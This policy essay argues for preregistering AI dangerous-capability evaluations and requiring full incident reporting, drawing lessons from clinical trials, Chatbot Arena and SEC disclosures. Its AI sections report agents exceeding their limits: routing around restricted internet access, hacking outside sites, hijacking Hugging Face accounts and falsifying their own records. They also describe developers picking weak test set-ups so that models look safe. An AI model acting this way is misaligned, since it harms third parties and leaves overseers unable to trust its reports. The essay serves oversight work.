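Registration works less well when the entry is vague. An outcome such as "improvement in depression" leaves researchers free to choose among several questionnaires and dates. In the COVID-19 study, only 44% of the main outcomes had a registry entry that specified both how and when researchers would measure them. The study of digestive diseases had to exclude 27 trials because their outcomes were too imprecise to compare. Vague entries make it harder to detect when researchers switch outcomes, so surveys of discrepancies probably understate how often this happens.

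Researchers can also register late. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, calls a registration retrospective if researchers file it after they start enrolling participants. American law's 21-day grace period does little harm in a trial that lasts for years. But a developer can finish an automated test in a few days or less, so the same grace period would let it see the score before registering the test.

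A third method is to edit the registry entry quietly. In 41 of the 292 German trials (14%), researchers had changed a main outcome after the trial started, but the latest registry entry matched the published paper, so a reader who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. The changes could be found only because the registries keep old versions. Researchers can also keep several different plans on record. The Oxford team found one trial with three different sets of outcomes, all from about the same time, in two registries and a protocol.

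Many of these lapses are probably careless rather than deliberate. A reporting rule does not need to distinguish between the two, because readers lose the same information either way.

### What a registered capability evaluation would fix

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, whereas a drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect. The developer therefore gains from a weak test. Weak tests are easy to produce, by accident or on purpose, because a model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers may improve its instructions, train it further or add *scaffolding*, software that gives the model tools and lets it work in several steps.

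To measure how much testing and scoring choices matter, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered a study plan and then scored about 60,000 answers from six leading models on four safety tests. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. A cruder way of detecting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras tested for traits such as bias and flattery, so the effects on tests of dangerous skills could be larger or smaller.

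Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing such choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results, mostly from general benchmarks, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. Developers' own reports were worse than outside evaluators'. For dangerous capabilities, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold when they report that a model gives no significant help with weapons.

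With a registered protocol, an agency could compare the report with the plan:

| What the protocol fixes | An entry that is specific enough | Sign of an undeclared change |
|---|---|---|
| **Task set** | 50 named tasks | The report gives a score out of 38 |
| **Scaffolding** | Web search, a code editor and a stated software version | The logs show no web searches |
| **Elicitation effort** | Two weeks of work by three specialists, with safeguards switched off | The logs cover two days |
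| **Attempts** | Ten per task; one success counts as solving it | The report gives the average success rate per attempt |
| **Pass threshold** | The model passes if it solves fewer than 25 tasks | The report calls 27 "near the threshold" and treats it as a pass |

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer could accurately describe the same model as "10% successful" or as able to solve most such tasks, depending on whether it allows one attempt or ten.

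### Choosing the best of five set-ups

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 25 of 50 tasks that involve correcting faulty laboratory procedures. The developer tries five set-ups:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 14 |
| Five attempts, no tools | 21 |
| One attempt, with tools | 22 |
| Five attempts, with tools | 31 |
| Five attempts, with tools and improved instructions | 36 |

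The system card reports the first result and says the model scored "well below the threshold". This is true of that set-up, but a person trying to make a weapon would use tools and try more than once. If the developer had registered the last set-up in advance, the agency would have expected a score for it and noticed that the report described a different test.

Choosing among results can mislead even when every set-up is equally good. Suppose the five differ only in trivial wording, and the model has a 56% chance of solving each task under all of them. It should solve 28 tasks on average, which is above the threshold, but by luck a single run will fall below 25 about 16% of the time. If the developer runs all five and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring result is

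1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

Reporting only the highest score would create the opposite error. A model with a 44% chance of success on each task belongs below the threshold, but it would reach 25 in at least one of five runs about 74% of the time. Averaging all five runs is much more reliable, and would make the riskier model look safe only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that results are independent across tasks and runs. The protocol should therefore state the number of runs and how the developer will combine their scores.

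### Proposals and early trials

Some evaluators already plan their tests this way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff write and approve their methods and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, before they start work on a new model. This also saves time when a release is imminent. But the institute leaves the final instructions and settings open because testers need to try the model first, and those choices would give a developer that wanted a low score the most freedom to produce one.

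Testers can close much of this gap by dividing up the tasks, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends. They try out instructions and settings on a set of practice tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and keep the rest unseen for the final test. They also record every setting they tried and rejected. A developer could therefore register its rule for choosing a set-up, such as "whichever set-up scores highest on the practice tasks", before it knows which set-up that will be. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice, but its guidance is for outside evaluators and does not bind developers.

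In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a fuller procedure. Evaluators choose their goals, methods and analysis, then file the plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before they collect data. Their final report explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues note that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, also recommend preregistration but give few details of how to do it. They illustrate their own procedure with six examples, five from published studies and one hypothetical. They concede that it is poorly suited to very short deadlines and may not cover everything a large developer does.

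*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how testers can make a plan hard to alter. Before testing three leading models, the researchers put their predictions, pass criteria, exact instructions and scoring programs into a single file for each part of the test. They identified each version of a file by its *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code.

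A hash would also let a developer register a dangerous test without revealing it. The developer could send the agency the hash before the test and the file afterwards, and the agency could confirm that the two match. Malicious users would learn nothing from the hash, and the tasks would not leak into the training data of future models. However, a developer could register hashes of five different plans and later produce only the convenient one. The agency should therefore number each registration and require the developer to hand over every file.

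### When the plan has to change

Measures can be fixed before a model is released, although developers may object that models and tests change too quickly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a protocol for unreleased models on 25 March 2026, with rules for deciding which ones would qualify. The study later applied the protocol to six new models from four developers. A frontier developer knows far more about its own next model than these researchers knew about the models they would test, so it should also be able to fix its measures in advance.

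Tests sometimes need to change because a task may contain an error, the answers may appear online, or every question may be too easy for a new model. The rule should allow changes as long as the developer dates and explains them. Gringras did this after discovering that some registered questions did not measure flattery as intended. Gringras added a better test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison, so readers can see what changed and decide whether the reason is convincing.

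A developer could abuse amendments by running the test, disliking the score and then finding a reason to change the plan. Each amendment should therefore state whether anyone had seen results under the old version. If so, the developer should report the results under both versions. A developer that found a broken task could explain why the old score was misleading, but would still have to report it. It could also run any number of unplanned tests, provided it labelled them as exploratory.

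A developer could register a weak test and follow the plan faithfully, so the agency should be able to read the plan and ask for changes before the test begins. Carro and colleagues point out that even small required changes discourage evaluators from secretly running a test before registering it, because the completed test would no longer match the approved plan.

A rule based on lessons from drug trials would require developers to register their measures before the first scored run, with no grace period. The registry would reject entries that left out any item in the protocol and keep every earlier version. The developer's report would list each registered measure beside its result, so that an official would not need hours to find a missing one. An undeclared change would be a violation in itself. Otherwise, developers could argue, as the editors of *Annals* did, that a discrepancy does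 not matter unless it alters the conclusion, and the agency would have to prove that it did.

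## Reporting every test and incident, not a selection

A developer can follow each of its registered plans exactly and still mislead readers by omitting some tests from its reports. This is *selective reporting*, which means disclosing some results or events and omitting others because of what they show. Readers can judge how serious the omissions are only if they know the *denominator*, the full count of tests run or events that occurred.

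Suppose a developer publishes ten tests of a model, one of which had an alarming result. If it ran only those ten, the alarming share is 10%. If it ran 40, the share could be from 2.5% to 78%, depending on what the other 30 found. An official who knows the total can work out how much the missing results could matter and how many to ask for, though not what they are.

### The antidepressant trials

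The best measurement of this problem comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held the full list of trials. A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, fix its methods in advance, and later submit the raw data. Doctors, however, learn about drugs largely from journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal record for 12 antidepressants.

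The FDA had records of 74 trials of these drugs, with 12,564 patients. It judged 38 positive, meaning the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome named in advance, and 24 negative. The researchers classed the other 12 as questionable, for example because the drug failed on the main outcome but succeeded on several others. They then looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

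| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive instead | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| **Questionable** | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Negative** | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| **Total** | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) were reported as positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive.

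The table also shows how much of the gap came from missing trials. If the articles had all agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and changing the message of 11 others raised it to 94%. Readers can detect the missing trials only from a full list, though prespecification can expose the changed messages.

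Selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective than they were. A drug's *effect size* is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. The average effect size was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by 11% to 69%. The drugs did outperform a placebo on average, so selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit.

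Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own system cards, so it is responsible for anything left out. The researchers also needed the regulator's files, and for the eight older drugs they used copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Nobody could obtain AI incident reports this way in California, New York or Illinois, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws.

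### What changed for newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues updated *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* in 2022, keeping the main title, and examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately (47%), compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Six were never published. The remaining two had each failed, but a single article pooled them, used a different method for patients who dropped out, and highlighted a positive result. Journals exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

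Five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, two successful and five failed. The journals published only the two successes, so a doctor who read every article would have seen only successful trials.

The update lists 30 trials and gives a public registration number for 22 of them. All 22 were published in a journal in some form, but six of the other eight were not. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to withhold a trial's results once the public knows the trial exists. It is weak evidence, though, because the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies published less.

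*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 US disclosure law applied to them. The share with results on the public register rose from 10% to 100%. Of 29 earlier trials that were not positive, 10 were not published in an article and 7 had a misleading one. All six later trials that were not positive had an article, and one of those articles was misleading, but six trials are too few to prove much. Turner and colleagues caution that such research covers only "pivotal" trials, and that companies and regulators often apply this label after a trial has succeeded. They think the new rules probably played a major role in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

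### A duty with almost no penalties

Many sponsors have missed the 2007 law's deadline for posting results. In a 2020 *Lancet* study, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. In 2022 the health department's inspector general checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that the results of 37 were late or missing.

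The FDA could have fined these sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had fined nobody when DeVito and colleagues published their study. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. Turner and colleagues point out that by early 2022 sponsors had accumulated over $5 billion in potential fines, which the government had not collected.

Medical journals got a faster response without the power to fine. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would publish a trial's results only if the researchers had registered the trial before it began. Over five months in 2005, registrations rose by 73%. Researchers wanted to publish, and editors could refuse them without going to court.

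The reporting duty also does not apply to most of the studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, which held more than 500,000 in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on the register whose results were overdue by the standards of good practice. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only four of these trials were clearly breaking American law, although a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials and so probably raised the number. Readers therefore cannot assume from an empty entry that the sponsor has broken the law. An AI register should mark which entries carry a duty to report.

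### Many variants, one published score

AI developers have similarly been able to choose among results on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high ranks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let developers test several unreleased variants of a model anonymously and publish a score only for the one they released. The paper identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

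To test whether this could affect the rankings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the higher-scoring copy benefits from the error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. On average, the better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points higher than a single submission, and the best of 27 would score about 20 points higher.

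The two sides disagreed more sharply about a simulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as people vote on the released model. LMArena's estimate seems to measure luck alone, whereas the simulation also included real differences in quality between variants. Choosing a better variant is a real improvement, so the larger figures overstate how much the rankings mislead.

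LMArena also denied favouring large companies, and said any developer could submit variants under a policy it published in March 2024. The researchers acknowledged that most of them worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena changed its rules in May 2025. If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. It still shares the scores of unreleased variants only with their developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that LMArena's reply skipped the most interesting point, that letting companies submit dozens of models and publish only the best score encourages them to game the system. He added that the hidden scores would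 help people judge how good a company is at building models.

New votes can correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena because users keep testing the model after its release. But few outsiders can repeat a developer's test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so a score that makes the model look safer than it is may go uncorrected for as long as the model is in use.

### Missing system cards

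The public can notice a missing system card more easily than a missing test, because a model's release is public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Journalists and researchers noticed all three gaps quickly, although no American law then required the documents.

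Judging by the companies' explanations, a developer might now avoid SB 53's transparency report by calling a release a preview or calling a modification minor. Outsiders also cannot count the models a developer uses only internally.

### The incident record

No public event marks an incident the way a release marks a new model. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for tracking and disclosing *misalignment*, its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) said the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) described agents hijacking users'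 accounts on Hugging Face and probing the site in May, nearly two months before the July attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about the "full universe of incidents" it knew of. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

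According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure framework. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. In the statement as Smalley quotes it, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

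Dividing 6 by 80 does not give the share of incidents that OpenAI disclosed. The company had announced the Hugging Face attack separately, one report may cover several events, and the two figures may use different periods and definitions. Outsiders cannot work out the true share because no rule defines what counts as one incident. The state obtained its figure through an investigation, and SB 53 does not require developers to report such a total.

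OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is partly justified. No other developer has published a comparable count, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI loses control of its agents unusually often or simply reported its failures to the state. The count is also hard to interpret without the number of agent runs. Eighty failures would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs but 0.0008% in 10 million. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from the public record, warn that the record depends on what organisations disclosed and so cannot show how often such incidents happen.

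### What outsiders found in public archives

Researchers have since found activity that was missing from the public record. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, searched the records of urlquery.net. This service visits web addresses to check them for security threats and publishes the results. Agents with restricted internet access had apparently been using the service to fetch pages. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released a dataset of about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

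The earliest strong evidence dates from 6 March 2026, about two months before any previously reported activity. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. The researchers also found that simpler requests for similar data were made in November 2025, but they were less sure that these came from the same agents.

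The records also show three attempts to hack data providers in May and June. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and they seem to have tried hacking only after ordinary requests for data failed. None appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues linked the second and third attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own.

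A week later, the same team's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* added failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Some of this evidence came from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. The researchers found no case in these datasets of agents reaching information that was not already public.

Much of this activity was minor, and the scans alone rarely identify the company behind an agent. But outsiders found it because the agents happened to use services that publish their records. If the agents had used a private service, outsiders would probably have found nothing.

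### Listing every test

Before first running an evaluation, a developer could obtain an identifier for it from a public authority. Its testing software could request the identifier automatically and record the date, the test and the exact version of the model. The system card would then list every identifier for that model, with a result or the reason there is none, and an official could find missing tests by comparing the card with the authority's records. Someone has to make that comparison, because published reports can differ from a register. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the register and the journal article in 74% of the late-stage clinical trials they checked.

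The rule must define what counts as a single evaluation. A workable unit is one version of a model tested on one set of tasks. Repeated runs would share an identifier, and the entry would state how many there were. With a broader unit, such as "biological testing", a developer could hide a bad result among nine good ones, much as the pooled antidepressant article obscured two failed trials. The register would fill with software checks if every run needed its own identifier.

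A regulator could copy medical journal editors and refuse to accept any test as evidence of safety unless the developer had registered it first. A developer does not know the result in advance, so it would have to register every test it might want to cite, including those that turn out badly.

Registering tests in advance works less well for AI than for drugs, because a developer can cheaply run a test in secret, see the result, and then register the test and repeat it. Computing logs could reveal these rehearsals, since developers' systems record which program ran, when and on which model. An inspector could pick jobs at random from the logs and ask for the register identifier of each one that was an evaluation. If a developer had left 5% of its evaluations off the register, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if it had hidden only one of 2,000,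 the same sample would find it just 3% of the time. Inspectors should therefore also choose some jobs deliberately, such as those run in the weeks before a release or those that use the most dangerous sets of tasks.

The logs do not always show why a program ran, so a developer could label a test as routine debugging. They may also miss tests run on an outside evaluator's computers. Because the developer controls the logs, the rule should require it to keep them for a fixed period and to store copies that its testing staff and agents cannot alter. Such copies matter because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records.

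### Counting incidents, including none

Developers cannot register incidents in advance, so the full count has to come from regular reports, such as a signed quarterly form that is due even when there is nothing to report. The American crash-reporting order of 2021, for example, required companies with automated vehicles to file a monthly report even if they had no new crashes. An official who knows which companies must file, and when, can spot a missing report as easily as a missing system card.

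The form should ask for more than a total:

- the number of agent runs, and the share that the developer monitored;
- the number of alerts from monitoring, and how many of them staff investigated;
- the number of incidents of each type, using definitions set by the authority;
- the identifier of any incident that the developer has already reported separately.

An official could then see at which stage events drop out of the count. A developer that reported 4,000 alerts, 12 investigations and no incidents would have to explain how it reached zero, even if the figure was accurate. Knowing the number of runs would also make comparisons between companies fairer, although a company that monitors its agents closely will still tend to report more incidents than a careless one.

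A signed return that reports zero incidents covers only what the company has noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended, so a return signed on 14 July could have honestly left it out. The form should therefore require developers to correct earlier returns when they discover more.

Outside discoveries such as Transluce's can help the authority estimate what is still missing. Suppose a developer's returns list 40 incidents in which agents reached outside systems. Independent researchers find 20 such incidents, and 10 of them are on the developer's list. The developer has therefore listed half of the incidents that the researchers found. If that is typical, its 40 are about half of the total:

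40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80.

Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the developer and the researchers find incidents independently. In practice, both are more likely to notice conspicuous incidents, which makes the estimate too low. The comparison cannot show whether the developer missed the other ten incidents or withheld them, but the authority can ask about each one.

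## Vague, bulky and redacted reports

A developer can register every test and list every incident but write the entries so that officials learn almost nothing from them. It can use wording general enough to fit any company, hide an important result in a very long document, describe something that has already happened as a possibility, or remove revealing details by summarising or redacting. Public companies have done all of this in their SEC filings. Researchers can compare those filings with what later happened to each company, so the evidence on vague reporting is much better for securities than for AI.

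### Generic wording

Since 2005, American companies have had to describe their most significant risks in a separate section of the annual report. The SEC requires a description but no figures, and critics complain that companies fill the section with *boilerplate*, standard text that would suit almost any company. When Eagle Materials, a building-materials supplier, wrote that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets, an SEC official called the statement "too broad and generic".

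Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the specificity of risk sections in annual reports. They counted the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in each section, then divided the total by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as the main supplier of its business in China scores higher than one that mentions "one supplier" in "one of our geographic segments". In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, companies used about five specific items per 100 words. They wrote less specifically about risk than in the rest of the report.

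Investors reacted slightly more to specific risk sections. When a section was one standard deviation more specific, the share price moved about 0.08 percentage points more in the three days around filing, compared with an average move of 4%. Hope and colleagues also matched each company's 2006 specificity score with its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required a risk section, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the score merely reflected some other trait of the company.

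The result for professional readers is more relevant to a regulator. Morgan Stanley analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. If they understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should tend to precede a large surprise in the share price. Across 627 observations, this held for companies whose risk sections were in the most specific fifth, but not for those in the least specific fifth. Even experts seem to judge risk poorly when a company describes it in general terms.

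Companies that spent heavily on research wrote less specifically, probably because they had more to lose to competitors. Frontier developers are research companies, so a rule that lets them choose the level of detail is likely to produce generic reports.

Counting the names and numbers in a report is only a rough guide to how informative it is, because a company can be specific about the wrong things. In experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific detail about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A developer could reassure readers by describing precisely how a model might escape its test environment, without telling them how often it escapes.

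### Excess length

By 2014 the average American annual report was about six times as long as in 1995. The median report in 2013 repeated about 3,300 words from elsewhere in the same document, and a reader needed 21.6 years of formal education to understand it fully, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*.

The education figure comes from a type of readability formula. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, used one called the Fog index:

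Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

If sentences average 25 words and 20% of the words are long, the index is 18, which Li's scale classes as unreadable. Li studied 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004 and found that companies with lower profits wrote longer reports that were harder to read. The effect was small, perhaps because anyone can look up this year's profit in the accounts. Li found a larger effect for whether profits would last, which the accounts cannot show. When profitable companies wrote complicated reports, their profits were less likely to last.

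Li suggested that managers may write obscurely to hide bad news. But a complicated business could also have both unstable profits and a long report, and the index counts ordinary words such as "company" as difficult. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that new accounting and SEC requirements explained most of the growth in report length between 1996 and 2013. Over the same period, the reports came to contain more boilerplate and became less specific. A regulator that responds to each vague report by requiring firms to cover another topic may therefore get longer reports that contain less information.

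A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that people use complexity deliberately. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin, who had earlier tested how people interpret silence, required senders to report a secret number truthfully. Senders could show the number plainly or as a string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and since they had nothing complicated to explain, the complexity was purely strategic. It helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes with complex reports, either because they did not suspect the sender's motive or because they overestimated their own ability to work out the answer.

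Readers also miss important changes in a long document. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the wording of American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with the wording of their earlier ones. Buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard models of risk predict. For changes to the risk section alone, the figure was over 22% a year, though it covers fewer years.

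Share prices barely moved when companies filed the changed reports. They fell over the following months, as the bad news came out in other ways. In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter filed a report with new warnings about one of its infusion pumps. It had previously written that additional charges related to the pump were possible, and now added that they could be "substantial". The share price did not react. About two months later, newspapers reported tighter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the price fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

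Cohen and colleagues point out that financial reports print last year's figures beside this year's in their tables but offer no such comparison for the text. That suggests an easy remedy for system cards, some of which run to well over 100 pages. A rule could require developers to publish each system card with the changes from the previous model's card marked, and each safety framework with the changes from its previous version marked. SB 53 does not require developers to mark changes to the wording of their frameworks.

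### Events described as possibilities

In 2020, hackers linked to Russian intelligence broke into many organisations through a compromised update to SolarWinds software. Four years later, the SEC charged four technology companies with misleading investors about how the attack had affected them. Check Point knew of an intrusion but kept using general language. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* quotes the company's statement that "We regularly face attempts by others to gain unauthorized access". Unisys also knew of intrusions but described cybersecurity risks as hypothetical.

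The other two companies disclosed the attack but played it down. Avaya said the intruder had accessed a "limited number" of email messages, according to PYMNTS, and Mimecast did not reveal the extent of the attack. All four settled. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million and Check Point $995,000, according to the SEC's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reposted. Two of the SEC's commissioners dissented, accusing the agency of regulating by enforcement and focusing on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

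In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against Google's parent company, Alphabet, holding that a warning about a cybersecurity risk may mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. The Supreme Court later took up a similar case against Facebook but dismissed it without a ruling. Lawyers responded to the Alphabet decision with more boilerplate. Mondaq's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advises companies to consider a disclaimer that describing a risk does not imply that it has yet to happen.

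An AI developer could easily do the same. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a statement that "models may attempt to reach systems outside their test environment" would have described a known event as a possibility. A reporting rule can prevent this by requiring the developer to state, beside each risk, how many times the event has occurred in the past year.

### Half-truths and silence

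American law calls a statement like Check Point's a *half-truth* if what it says is accurate but it leaves out information readers need to avoid being misled. A *pure omission* is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how Rule 10b-5(b), one of the main American rules against securities fraud, treats each.

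Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit of 0.5% for ships' fuel from 2020, which threatened demand for storage. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation had obliged Macquarie to disclose known trends that were likely to affect its income, and that its silence was therefore fraudulent.

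The court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids leaving out a fact needed to make "the statements made" not misleading, so an investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, even if the omission broke a separate duty to disclose. The court contrasted this rule with a provision on share offerings that expressly creates liability for omitting required facts. It also noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements, so the decision limits private lawsuits but leaves the duty to disclose in place.

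SB 53 combines a duty to publish with a ban on misleading statements. Suppose a developer gets one alarming result in ten tests for biological danger and writes only that the model "provided limited assistance on average". The attorney general could argue that this is a misleading half-truth. The developer could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, since the legislature exempted such statements in its final amendments. If the developer says nothing about biology, the attorney general has no statement to challenge and would have to prove that the law required a summary of those tests.

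A ban on half-truths gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write less, because specific claims are easier to check. The SEC could check a particular claim in Avaya's account of its emails, which it could not have done with a vaguer account. The ban works best alongside a list of facts that the developer must state, so that leaving one out is itself a violation.

### Summaries and redactions

SB 53 often requires firms to disclose less than the underlying document. Firms need to give the public and the state only "summaries" of their risk assessments, and an incident report needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

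American courts use the same phrase for the opening document in a civil lawsuit, but the other side can later demand records and question witnesses. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but does not require a fuller account. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI might have written: "During an internal evaluation, models gained unauthorised access to another company's servers. The access has ended." Both sentences would have been true, but they would have left out that about 700 agents took part, that some had falsified records, and that an agent had reached the internet without permission in May.

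The law is stricter about redactions than about summaries, since a developer must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text. But the developer initially decides what to redact. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the bill mentions no official who must approve redactions and no duty to send the state the full text.

Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out part of an important contract had to give the SEC the full text and ask permission. Companies can now generally redact first, and the SEC can ask for the original afterwards. Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson reported in 2016 that, even under the older rule, nearly 40% of companies going public had redacted something from their filings. These companies also sold their shares further below the price the shares soon reached than other companies did,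 which suggests that investors paid less because information was missing. People exposed to a catastrophic risk cannot penalize a developer in this way.
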